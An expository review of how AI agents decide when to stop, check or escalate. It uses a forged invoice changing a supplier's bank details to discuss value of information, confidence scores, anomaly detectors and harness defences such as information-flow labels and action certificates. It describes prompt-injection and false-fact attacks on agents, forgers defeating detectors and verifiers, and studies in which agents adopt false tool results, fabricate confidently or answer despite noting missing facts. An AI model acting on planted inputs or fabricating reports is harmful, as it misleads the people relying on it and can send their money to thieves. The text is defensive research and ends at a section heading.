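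*VoI = Σ P(y) · V(b after answer y) − V(b)*

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. The agent asks if this exceeds the cost of asking. In the example, the best action without a check loses £198 and a perfect check removes that loss, so it is worth £198 and the agent should spend the £25. If the chance of forgery were 1 in 10,000, paying straight away would lose only £4 on average, and the call would not be worth making.

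With these costs, the agent should pay if the chance of forgery is below 1 in 1,600, check if it is between that and 87.5%, and otherwise hold the payment without a check. (In practice, the company would probably want to call even then, to warn the supplier that somebody is impersonating it.)

The formula also assigns no value to checks that would not change the agent's beliefs, such as replying to the suspicious email to ask for confirmation. An agent that counts the questions it asks, or treats getting an answer as reassurance, would miss this.

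Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The model estimated its own beliefs, simulated the possible answers to each question and asked the most valuable one, stopping when no question was worth the penalty for asking it. In 18 of 20 conditions, this matched or beat the best alternative, including confidence thresholds tuned separately for each task and penalty. In one version of the guessing game, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best threshold. However, none of these tasks included anyone trying to deceive the agent. An agent that wrongly expects a thief to answer honestly will put a high value on asking the thief.

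A related measure avoids probabilities. For *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which a person knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. For each missing fact, a solver looks for the plan that does best in the worse of two cases, one where the fact holds and one where it doesn't. The loss that remains is the regret from not asking. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so its regret is zero once the other facts are known. The price of maltose does change the recipe, so it is worth asking about.

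Agents were poor at recognizing which facts the best plan depended on. Four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of the facts that didn't. Their first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks. With all the facts from the start, that fell to 5% to 28%, so the models could mostly do the planning itself.

Regret is a good way to decide which inputs deserve attention because it is close to the definition of a critical input. Both ignore how likely a bad outcome is, so regret is less useful for deciding whether a check is worth doing. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of forgery the same as an even chance.

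### Stopping partway through a task

Most of the steps an agent takes to pay an invoice don't commit the company to anything. While the account number is still in doubt, the agent can match the invoice to the purchase order, fill in the transfer form and prepare a question for the controller, but it has to stop before it sends the money.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact undo, those that can be made good with effort or expense, and those that cannot be made good. A better model or prompt does not make an action easier to reverse once the agent has taken it. Developers can only change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or reorder the work so that irreversible steps come last. *MemTX* (2026) applies this to an agent's memory. Its software lets reversible tools run freely but blocks a refund until the agent has settled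 its belief that the customer is eligible.

Doing the reversible work first has another benefit, which is that the agent may learn something on the way. While matching the invoice, it might find a note of a call in which the supplier confirmed the new account. Shaikh treats the choice as an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent compares the cost of escalating now with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of acting well after it:

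*V(b) = min { cost of escalating, cost of one step + expected V(b after the step) }*

Waiting can improve the agent's decision even though it doesn't raise the agent's confidence on average. If waiting did raise it, the agent should have been more confident already. The agent will sometimes learn enough to avoid an unnecessary escalation or a mistake. But looking for more evidence may use up the time the controller needs to make a call before the bank's cut-off.

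Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, work out a similar rule for a model reasoning through a problem. At every token, the model can continue or abstain. The reward is 1 for a right final answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed *r* for abstaining, where *r* represents the value of the fallback, such as a human expert. The paper defines the value of a partial answer as the expected reward from finishing it, which in this setting is the chance that the final answer will be right. The model should abstain as soon as this value falls below *r*.

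For a single decision, this is Chow's rule with a threshold of *r*. In the invoice case, if paying a genuine invoice scores 1 and paying a forged one scores 0, a £25 check that always works scores *1 − 25/40,000*, so *r* is 0.999375.

The proof that the rule never does worse than always finishing works backwards from the end of the answer. Wherever the value is below *r*, abstaining improves the expected reward, and everywhere else the rule lets the model continue. Comparing the rule with one that decides at a single fixed point is harder, because an answer with a low value early on may recover by then, and a model that waited would benefit. The guarantee that the rule does no worse than this alternative therefore requires that low-value answers don't recover before the fixed point.

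To estimate the value, Davidov and colleagues trained a small network on the model's internal activations. On olympiad mathematics problems, Microsoft's Phi-3 model got 16% right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. A stronger Qwen model got 43% right when it answered everything and 91% when it abstained on 90% of the problems, compared with 75% for the best fixed-point method.

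Two features limit how far this applies to payments. First, the rule saves computing time by stopping early, but a few thousand tokens cost almost nothing next to £40,000, so the accounts agent has little reason to stop before it reaches the transfer. Second, the reward for abstaining is fixed, whereas an agent's actions can change what its fallback is worth, as with the models that cancelled a flight too early. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue more generally that an irreversible action taken early limits later corrections, so its downside includes everything that follows from it. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting the reward for abstaining depend on the state of the task, but leave this to future work.

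### What the rule assumes

All these rules rest on four assumptions:

1. The costs of an error and a check are known.
2. The estimate of the chance of error is sound.
3. The reviewer does better than the agent.
4. The reviewer has attention to spare.

The second assumption matters because *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors. The third fails if the reviewer has read only the same forged email. The fourth can fail because reviewers have limited time. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, suspicious payments go through if no analyst is free in time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) limits how many cases each fraud analyst can receive.

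### Are the costs known?

The harm from an error seems easier to measure in payments than in most fields, because the invoice states the amount at risk. In medicine or education, somebody has to estimate how bad each error would be. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for 15,000 questions by having language models look at four at a time and pick the ones where a mistake would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model turned these choices into a relative harm score for each question, rather than a sum of money, and people checked a sample.

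Lei and colleagues also penalize unnecessary refusals, since a user who gets no answer has to go elsewhere. If the penalty is *R* for such a refusal and *λ* for an error, the threshold for answering falls to *(λ − R) / (1 + λ)*. For λ = 9, a refusal penalty of 2 lowers it from 90% to 70%. Ignoring the harm of unnecessary refusals can therefore make an agent far too cautious. Under this scoring, a more capable model can score lower. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, against 61% for the older GPT-5, but it declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, against 80%, and scored slightly lower overall.

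In the accounts department, both *c* and *L* are less certain than they look. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates the cost of review as review time multiplied by the reviewer's hourly rate. On that basis, £25 would cover half an hour at £50 an hour, but that figure leaves out any harm from the delay to the supplier.

The loss could be lower than £40,000, because British businesses recovered about 38% of what they lost to this fraud in 2025. If the company expects to recover the same share, its loss is about £25,000 and the threshold rises from 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 1,000. The loss could also be much higher than the invoice if the false account number gets into the supplier's record and diverts later payments. The 62.5% threshold, which is right for a single £40 payment, is therefore far too high for a change to the register.

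Suppose that 1% of emailed changes are forged. If a check costs £25, calling is worthwhile for payments above £2,500. If the true cost is anywhere between £10 and £100, the break-even payment is between £1,000 and £10,000. This uncertainty affects whether to call about a £3,000 invoice, but the company should call about a £40,000 payment for any cost in that range. So the first assumption holds well enough where the stakes are highest, provided that the company counts the later payments too.

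A company may know what errors and escalations cost and still have an agent that ignores those costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate their predictions were likely to be and measured the accuracy at which each would escalate half the time. For GPT-5-mini it was 53%. Llama 3.3 70B was estimated to escalate more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. The researchers then told the models that an error cost four times as much as escalating, which makes escalating the better choice when accuracy is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct decisions rose only from 62% to 64%, but reached 79% when the model could also reason at length first. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% with more reasoning.

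In other tests too, models often answered when refusing would have scored better. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested a scoring rule that gave nothing for a right answer and took a point off for a wrong one. Refusing was always best under this rule, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stakes by moving the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. In an earlier test that Moon describes, four larger, frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all scored worse than if they had abstained every time.

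Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, to a corrected version of the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was right. This guarantees that a higher threshold never leads to more answers. But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of questions and used it on another, this method did worse at the 75% threshold than offering the models the words "I abstain". Applying the threshold in the harness does not help if the probability is wrong. A harness rule that requires a call before any payment to a new account does not depend on that probability.

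## What confidence scores and anomaly detectors can notice

A company can require a phone call to confirm every change of bank details because it knows that criminals target them. It cannot write such a rule for every input that might be false, so an agent also needs a way to notice suspect inputs that no rule covers. Researchers have tried confidence scores, which estimate how likely the model's answer is to be right, and anomaly detectors, which measure how unusual an input is.

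### Measuring a model's confidence

The cheapest score comes from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens it writes. Multiplying them gives the model's probability for the whole reply. Long replies get a low product even if the model is sure of every word, so researchers often take a root that gives an average per token. For *L* tokens with probabilities *p₁* to *p_L*:

*score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)*

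Suppose the accounts agent copies an eight-digit account number from the email, one token per digit, and gives each digit a probability of 0.99. The product of the eight probabilities is about 0.92, and the score is 0.99. The score is high because copying digits is easy.

Many leading models don't reveal these probabilities, as Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*. But an operator can ask any model how sure it is and use the number it gives, which is called stated or verbalised confidence. If the probabilities are available, the operator can also ask the model whether its work is right and read off the probability it puts on "True".

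A third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Two answers can differ in wording but not in meaning, so An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, sample ten answers and use a second model to test whether one implies the other in both directions. Answers that do go into the same group, and the size of an answer's group serves as the confidence in it. Semantic entropy summarises the groups in one number:

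*entropy = −Σ p(C) log p(C)*

Here *p(C)* is the share of the samples in group *C*. If all ten samples name the new account, the entropy is zero. If five name the new account and five the old one, it is 0.69, the highest value for two groups. Measuring entropy would therefore expose an agent that switches between the two accounts, but not one that accepts the email every time.

Finally, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to each token. Davidov and colleagues' network for predicting right answers was a probe. Probes can pick up information that the model doesn't act on. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) found that the open-weight Qwen3 models represent internally that a question lacks a necessary fact, even when they go on to answer it.

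### How well the scores predict failure

The usual metric is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A model's stated confidence can be worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36 for four families of open models, which were more confident in their fabricated answers than in their correct ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a commercial model that runs on users' devices. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8% and barely varied, and the AUROC was 0.47.

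An agent's confidence score has to cover a whole run of tool calls and messages. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested such scores with five models on four sets of tasks, three of them in customer service for an airline, a phone company and a shop. They picked the best score of each type for each model and task set, which inflates the results. The average AUROC was 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for the model's assessment of its own run, and 0.71 for agreement between the tools used in repeated runs.

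Token-probability scores were also erratic. Of 240 combinations of score, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. For Qwen3.5-9B on the phone company's tasks, averaging one score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23. A developer would have to test the score on that model and those tasks to know which version to use.

The agreement scores have two drawbacks for payments. The version that got 0.71 compares which types of tool each run used and ignores the values passed to them, so two runs that pay different accounts with the same tools count as perfect agreement. It also needs several finished runs of the task, so the accounts department can use it only in a simulation, because four real runs would send the £40,000 four times. Bouchard and Chauhan warn against using any of these scores as a safety gate without testing it in the setting where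 it will be used.

Results for larger models are no better. Oh and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the shop's and phone company's tasks, and found AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran four models for up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps, when agents tend to make payments.

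Lin and colleagues also show that accurate confidence at each step does not give accurate confidence in the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, is right 95% of the time at each, and reports 95% confidence each time. With these same step-by-step figures, it completes about 60% of runs without an error if its errors are independent, 95% if they all fall in the same runs, and 50% if no two fall in the same run. Lin and colleagues found that errors in real runs are linked, so multiplying the step confidences together gives the wrong confidence for the run.

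Reading more material can make an agent more confident without making it right. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, examined questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got wrong both with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 88% when it answered from memory and 95% after it was trained to use web search. On competition mathematics, training it to run code lowered that average from 97% to 87%. Code that fails returns an error, but a search nearly always returns something that looks like support. The accounts agent's mailbox is more like a search engine in this respect.

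### Questions that cannot be answered

A model might at least notice when it lacks the information to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed doubt or pointed out the problem instead of answering outright. Another language model classified the responses, matching human labels 88% of the time.

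None of the 20 models did well on every set of questions. Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a medical set, and larger versions of Llama did hardly better than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason at length did worse, abstaining 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on. They often mentioned the doubt in their reasoning, then supplied the missing fact themselves and gave a definite answer.

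Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later tests show the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with 83 people. All the models were worse than the people at recognising unanswerable questions, and the gap between answering and abstaining was larger than in versions of the same models without reasoning training. Yet the models had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. Li and Gu found that when Qwen3-4B's reasoning states that a fact is missing, the model still answers more than 40% of the time.

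These models often notice that a question is unanswerable but answer anyway, which is easier to change than a failure to notice. Qwen3-4B abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions by default and on 75% when Li and Gu added two sentences telling it to answer if it could and otherwise abstain. It still answered about as many answerable questions correctly. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports a similar increase for leading models that read both images and text. Under ordinary prompts, they answered nearly every unanswerable question. In one comparison, a strongly worded instruction to abstain raised correct abstention on these questions from 1% to 41%.

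Progress on such questions would help an accounts agent that has no account number, but the forged email supplies one. The agent then has a complete and answerable question, so a model with a perfect score on *AbstentionBench* could still pay the thief.

### Unusual inputs

Anomaly detectors set the answer aside and look at the input. One family, called out-of-distribution detection, tries to recognise inputs unlike those on which developers trained the model. A common method takes the activations *e(x)* just before the model's output and measures how far they lie from the nearest group of training examples:

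*distance = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)*

Here *μ_c* is the average activation for class *c*, and *Σ* measures how much the activations vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for more in directions where training examples vary little. A simpler method flags any input whose top class probability is low.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the distance method detects unusual activations and confidence scores detect doubt between known classes, but neither measures whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance method separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, because the classifier had never needed the features that distinguish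 a dog from a cat. They also trained a classifier on examples of both familiar and foreign inputs, an advantage that real detectors don't have, and it still could not fully separate the harder sets.

A detector trained on a supplier's past emails would have the same problem. It would flag a genuine notice that a foreign company had bought the supplier, because no earlier email resembled it. It could easily miss a forgery that copied the supplier's usual layout and was sent as a reply in an existing thread.

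Conformal methods turn a score into a rule with a guaranteed rate of false alarms. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to halt a model that is reasoning about an unanswerable question. Every 250 tokens, the software calculates the density of phrases of doubt, such as "impossible to determine", in the reasoning so far. It first does this for a set of answerable questions and uses the highest density in each to set a threshold. It then halts any new reasoning whose density exceeds that threshold.

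Suppose an operator has 199 answerable questions for calibration and will accept false alarms on 5% of answerable questions. The threshold is then the 190th-smallest of the 199 recorded values. If the next question is also answerable and comes from the same source, its value is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

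The argument assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. Xie and colleagues note that real use rarely meets this condition, and they deliberately test their method on questions that differ from the calibration set. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A company that calibrated a detector on genuine emails would know that the detector stops at most 5% of them, but not what share of forgeries it stops. The company could instead calibrate on past forgeries to limit the share missed, but that limit would depend on future forgeries resembling past ones, which the thief controls.

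### Confidence in the answer and the source of the input

Oh and colleagues split the uncertainty of an agent's run into uncertainty about the agent's actions, given what it has read, and uncertainty about what users and tools send back. Most existing scores measure only the first. When they used the agent's own token probabilities to estimate how predictable a simulated user's messages were, the estimates differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages. Even a perfect estimate would not show whether a message was true, since a forged email can be predictable and a genuine one can be surprising. Oh and colleagues exclude deliberately false inputs from their framework.

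A confidence score rates the model's answer given its input, so even a better score can't show where the input came from. The accounts agent can have a very high confidence score for copying the account number correctly without having established who sent it. Software that tracks the source of each input can supply some of that information.

Suppose a thief controls a supplier's mailbox and sends the email the supplier would have sent on changing banks, but with a different account number. The agent would read the same text in both cases except for a few digits, which don't show who owns the account. Scores from token probabilities, repeated samples and probes depend only on the model and the text it has read, so they would be the same for the genuine email and the forgery, apart from random variation.

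The operator could ask the agent how likely it is that the account belongs to the supplier, instead of whether it copied the number correctly. If 1% of emailed changes are forged, a well-calibrated agent would answer 99%. That answer is useful because a 1% chance of losing £40,000 easily justifies a £25 call under the rule that compares the chance of forgery with *c/L*. But the agent would have to learn the 1% from the company's records of past fraud, and it would give the same 99% for every well-made email, genuine or forged.

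### What a flag is worth

Most forgeries are imperfect, so a detector can catch some of them. Suppose that 1 payment in 2,000 is forged, and that a detector flags 95% of forgeries and 2% of genuine payments. Out of 100,000 payments, the detector flags 47 or 48 of the 50 forged ones and 1,999 of the 99,950 genuine ones. About 2.3% of the roughly 2,047 flagged payments are therefore forged.

A detector that catches 95% of forgeries therefore raises 42 false alarms for every forgery it finds, because genuine payments are much more common. Flags on larger payments are still worth checking. A flagged payment has a 0.0232 chance of being forged, so if a check costs £25 and always works, it pays for itself on flagged payments above 25/0.0232, or about £1,080. Without a detector, the chance of forgery is 1 in 2,000, and a check pays for itself only above £50,000.

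Now suppose the forger studies normal payments and imitates them until the detector flags only 2% of forgeries, the same rate at which it flags genuine payments.

| Per 100,000 payments | Forged | Genuine | Share forged | A £25 check pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, ordinary forger | 47.5 | 1,999 | 2.3% | £1,080 |
| Not flagged, ordinary forger | 2.5 | 97,951 | 0.003% | £980,000 |
| Flagged, imitating forger | 1 | 1,999 | 0.05% | £50,000 |
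| Not flagged, imitating forger | 49 | 97,951 | 0.05% | £50,000 |

With the imitating forger, flagged payments are no more likely to be forged than unflagged ones. The department would still spend about £50,000 on 2,000 checks and find one forgery.

The unflagged payments are the larger danger, because a department that trusts the detector will stop checking them. Among emailed changes of bank details, 1% are forged. If the detector works as it did at first, an unflagged change has a 1 in 1,940 chance of being a forgery. On a £40,000 payment, that is an expected loss of about £21, so the £25 call no longer seems worth making. Once the forger has learned to pass as normal, the chance returns to 1% and the expected loss to £400. By then the company, relying on the detector, would have dropped the call, which was the one check the forger could not fake. A company can safely use a detector to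 add checks to those its rules require, but using one to waive required checks gives forgers a reason to defeat it.

### Where detectors help

Many forgers carelessly misspell the supplier's name or ask for payment to a country where the supplier has never had an account, and they may not know what its normal payments look like. A detector helps a payments controller find many more of these forgeries in the same amount of time. If the controller can check 2,047 payments out of 100,000, checking the ones the detector flags would find 47 or 48 forgeries, compared with about one if the payments were chosen at random.

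Broken tools and stale data are even easier to detect, because nobody designed them to look normal. A simple check in the harness can catch the old date on a supplier record that nobody has updated for six years, or an amount ten times the usual one that a faulty currency converter might return.

By default, agents notice error messages much more often than wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, introduced faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The models treated the result as a problem 91% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error, and 59% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials where Kraishan had changed nothing, partly because the test software produced some errors of its own. The models were therefore only about twice as likely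 to complain about a normal-looking result when it was wrong as when it was right. Prompting the agent to check each result did not help.

Noticing a fault doesn't always change what the agent does. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted tool results, and on average they adopted 68% of the false results from web search. Some questioned the result in their reasoning, or even stated the right answer, but still passed on the false one, rarely with a warning. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication. The share reached 38% when the tool returned only part of the data, but agents tended to admit failure when the tool refused outright. Fabrications fell when a second model checked the agent's work against the tools' structured outputs and told the agent what to correct.

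In online shopping tasks, *RITE* (2026) found that a simple checker made agents notice silent errors and fetch the data again more often, but complete only slightly more tasks. Repairing a wrong value requires the agent to find the right one. The accounts agent has an easier option when a detector flags a payment, since it can hold the payment and pass the flag to the controller.

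## Tracking where inputs come from and blocking unsupported actions

A detector judges an email by its content, which a careful forger can make look right. The harness has better information because it ran the tool call that fetched the email, so it can label the text with its source. It can keep that label on the text as the agent works and check it before any money moves. A checkpoint is a rule in the harness that inspects a tool call before it runs and can block it. For example, a checkpoint in the accounts department might require the account number in a transfer to come from the supplier register, however genuine the email looks.

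### Labels that travel with the data

Computer scientists have studied this approach, known as information-flow control, since the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt it to language-model agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. In its simplest form, every piece of data has an integrity label, either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). When a tool or model combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any of them was. With ⊔ for this operation, called the join:

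*T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U*

A tool call's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the records the tool read. Anything the tool writes gets the same label. A more detailed version replaces T and U with a list of everyone who could have written the data, and joins labels by merging the lists.

For a consequential action such as a transfer, the basic policy is that the call and all its arguments must be trusted. The forged account number then gets this far:

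1. The manager's instruction to pay the invoice enters the context with the label T.
2. The agent opens the mailbox, and the harness labels the text of the email U, because anybody can send an email.
3. The model reads the email. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context shaped what the model writes next, so the harness labels all of it U.
4. The agent requests a transfer to the new account. The request is untrusted, and the harness blocks it.

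The harness would also have blocked a transfer to the old account, since the model would have written that request after reading the email. One email is enough to block every payment for the rest of the task. Security researchers call this problem label creep.

FIDES avoids it by keeping the email out of the main model's context. The harness stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. When the agent needs the account number, a second model, which has no tools, reads the email and puts the number into another variable labelled U. The main model can pass that variable to a tool without seeing the number. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this arrangement to the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

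Now the decision to pay depends only on the manager's instruction, so it stays trusted, while the number from the email is still untrusted. The harness blocks the transfer if the agent puts that number in the payee field, but allows it if the agent uses the number from the register. The policy can also set a different standard for each field, for example by requiring a trusted payee but accepting an untrusted payment reference.

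The same labels can protect next month's payment if they outlast the session. If the agent copies the new number into the supplier register, the entry is untrusted because it came from the email. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a long-term memory in which stored text can never change its label. Untrusted text becomes trusted only when the software displays it word for word and receives a confirmation. The software then saves a confirmed copy and leaves the original unchanged, so a mistaken confirmation would create a trusted copy of a wrong number.

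Labels are harder to carry through a language model than through an ordinary program. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a model may rewrite or summarise untrusted text, or use it only to choose the next step. If the word "urgent" in an email makes the agent pay today instead of next week, nothing from the email appears in the transfer. Costa and colleagues prove their guarantee for direct flows of data, but not for this kind of influence.

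*Agent-Sentry* (2026) takes a lighter approach and requires the model to report the source of each argument when it calls a tool. This is easy to add to an existing agent, but a model that has confused the email with the register may report the wrong source. A label that the harness attaches when the data arrives avoids this error because it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

### What labels stop and what they cost

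Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o carried out 152 of the planted instructions. With the policy checks on, FIDES carried out none. However, the researchers had labelled every field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, so no attack could arrive through a field marked as trusted. A company would have to work out for itself which fields an attacker can reach.

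The checks also stopped legitimate work. The ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without checks and 37.5% with them. FIDES, which hides untrusted text, completed 52.5% with the checks on. Many of the failures were intended, because some tasks, such as reading a file and following the instructions in it, require actions the policy forbids. But some ordinary work, such as paying an invoice that arrives by email, is similar to those tasks.

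*Trident* (2026) tries to recover some of this lost work, and its main example closely resembles the invoice case. A caterer's email contains a bill, some requests and a planted line announcing new bank details. Before any model reads the email, one model selects rules for the task using only the user's request and templates an administrator wrote. One template allows a single payment of up to $5,000 to an account on a vendor's record.

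A second model reads the email and answers narrow questions about it, such as which of the three vendors on file sent the bill. A third model plans the work from those answers. The email can therefore influence which vendor gets paid and how much, up to the cap, but it cannot supply the account number. If the agent tries to pay the account in the email, the harness blocks the payment without asking the user, who cannot override the block. In the accounts department, this would stop a manager fooled by the same email from approving the payment.

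The test set for this system has 45 tasks, 21 of them in banking, and nearly all require the agent to base part of its plan on untrusted text. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, FIDES completed 4.4% of them under its strict policy. CaMeL, an earlier design that writes the whole plan before reading any data, completed 7.4%. The new system completed 60.7%, and 54.2% under attack. However, when FIDES could request user approval for blocked calls, it completed 75.2% of attacked tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 64.4% for the new system.

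Relying on user approval brings back some of the risk. In these tasks, no attack on either system succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. When the user approved everything, 6.0% to 6.5% of attacks succeeded on FIDES and 3.4% to 4.8% on the newer system. Real users fall somewhere in between, and a busy manager would probably approve a well-made invoice from a known supplier.

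*Trident* also limits how much an attacker can steer the plan. Each yes-or-no answer about the email uses up one bit of a fixed budget, and a choice among three vendors uses log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the budget is *b* bits, and everything outside the attacker's control stays the same, the attacker can bring about at most

*2^b*

different courses of action. The proof is sound, but the bound is loose in practice. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits on answers and another 5 to 10 on reports of whether a step had worked, and even 24 bits would allow about 16.8 million courses of action. The budgets never ran out in the main tests, so the good results came from hiding the text, the rules on payees and the user's review.

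### Certificates for the facts an action needs

A system can also start from the action and list the facts that must be true before it runs, rather than label data and restrict where it may go. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) does this for agents that read screenshots, documents and web pages. It calls a fact action-critical if changing it, with the user's instruction and the policy held fixed, would change whether the right decision is to allow the action, ask about it or block it. This is close to the definition of a critical input, but it leaves out the size of the loss.

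Each tool has a list of the facts it needs. Sending an email, for example, requires a trusted recipient, a body that matches what the user wanted and permission to attach the file. Separate programs called verifiers examine the evidence and issue certificates, which record the fact, its source, the verifier that checked it, the time and a trust label. The model can propose an action, but nothing it writes counts as a certificate. The harness allows the action if every fact has a suitable certificate. If the evidence is incomplete and the action is reversible, the harness asks before allowing it. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or a required source is missing.

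For the transfer, the list would include the fact that the account belongs to the supplier. A program that reads the email can certify that the email contains a certain account number, labeled "untrusted", but not who owns the account. A record of the controller's phone call could certify ownership, so the transfer waits until that record exists.

Zhang and colleagues bound the chance that an unsupported statement by the model gets an action through:

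*P(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p*

Here *δ_schema* is the chance that the tool's list omits a necessary fact, *δ_impl* is the chance that a bug lets the call bypass the check, and *ε_p* is the chance that a verifier wrongly certifies the unsupported fact *p*. The sum runs over the unsupported facts on the list. If the list omits ownership of the account, *δ_schema* is 1 for the forged invoice, and even perfect verifiers would not help.

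In 200 constructed tasks, the full system carried out none of 140 unsafe actions and completed all 60 safe ones. With so few tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.67%, the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval. Half of the unsafe tasks gave the agent a false fact and no planted command, so they resemble the forged email more closely than most security tests do. When the system consulted only one verifier, 40% of these false-fact attacks succeeded.

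The paper also reports no unsafe actions in 7,488 recorded tasks, but the researchers assumed that every certificate in those tasks was correct, so this result only confirms that the gate follows its own rules. The same recordings are more informative about written instructions. An agent with only a safety instruction in its prompt carried out 51% of the unsafe actions that came from planted commands and 86% of those that came from false beliefs.

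Using several verifiers helps only if an attacker cannot fool them all at once. The verifiers in the study read a web page's code, its visible text and the description that browsers provide for blind users, all of which come from the same page. When the researchers attacked unprotected verifiers jointly, every attack got past the combined check.

### Crediting a claim to the right source

An agent that stops also has to tell somebody why, and it may name the wrong source. For example, it might write to the controller that "the supplier register confirms the new account" when the account number appears only in the email. A checker that searches all the agent's material together would find the number in the email and accept the sentence.

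In *ProvenanceGuard*, Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026) built a checker for this kind of mistake. It splits an answer into single claims, finds the source whose text is most similar to each one, and uses a small language model to test whether that source supports the claim. Then it compares the source it found with the one the answer credits. In the example, it should trace the account number to the email and block the sentence about the register.

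The researchers tested the checker on the answers of a medical agent that used patient records and published research. On 361 claims it had not trained on, the checker blocked 99.3% of those it should have blocked, but about a third of its blocks were mistaken. With at most two sources to choose from, it found the right one for 86% of the claims that had one. That fell to 50% on a harder set with many similar sources, and to 39% when those sources included a record on the same topic from the wrong patient. An accounts department has the same difficulty with suppliers whose records look alike.

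The checker also caught all 50 errors in a test where the researchers deliberately credited facts to the wrong kind of source. These were easy cases with one clear swap each. The checker can improve the report that the controller reads, but it is a poor basis for releasing a payment. The harness can record the account number's source when the number arrives, so it doesn't need to infer the source from the wording later.

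### Three checks around a tool call

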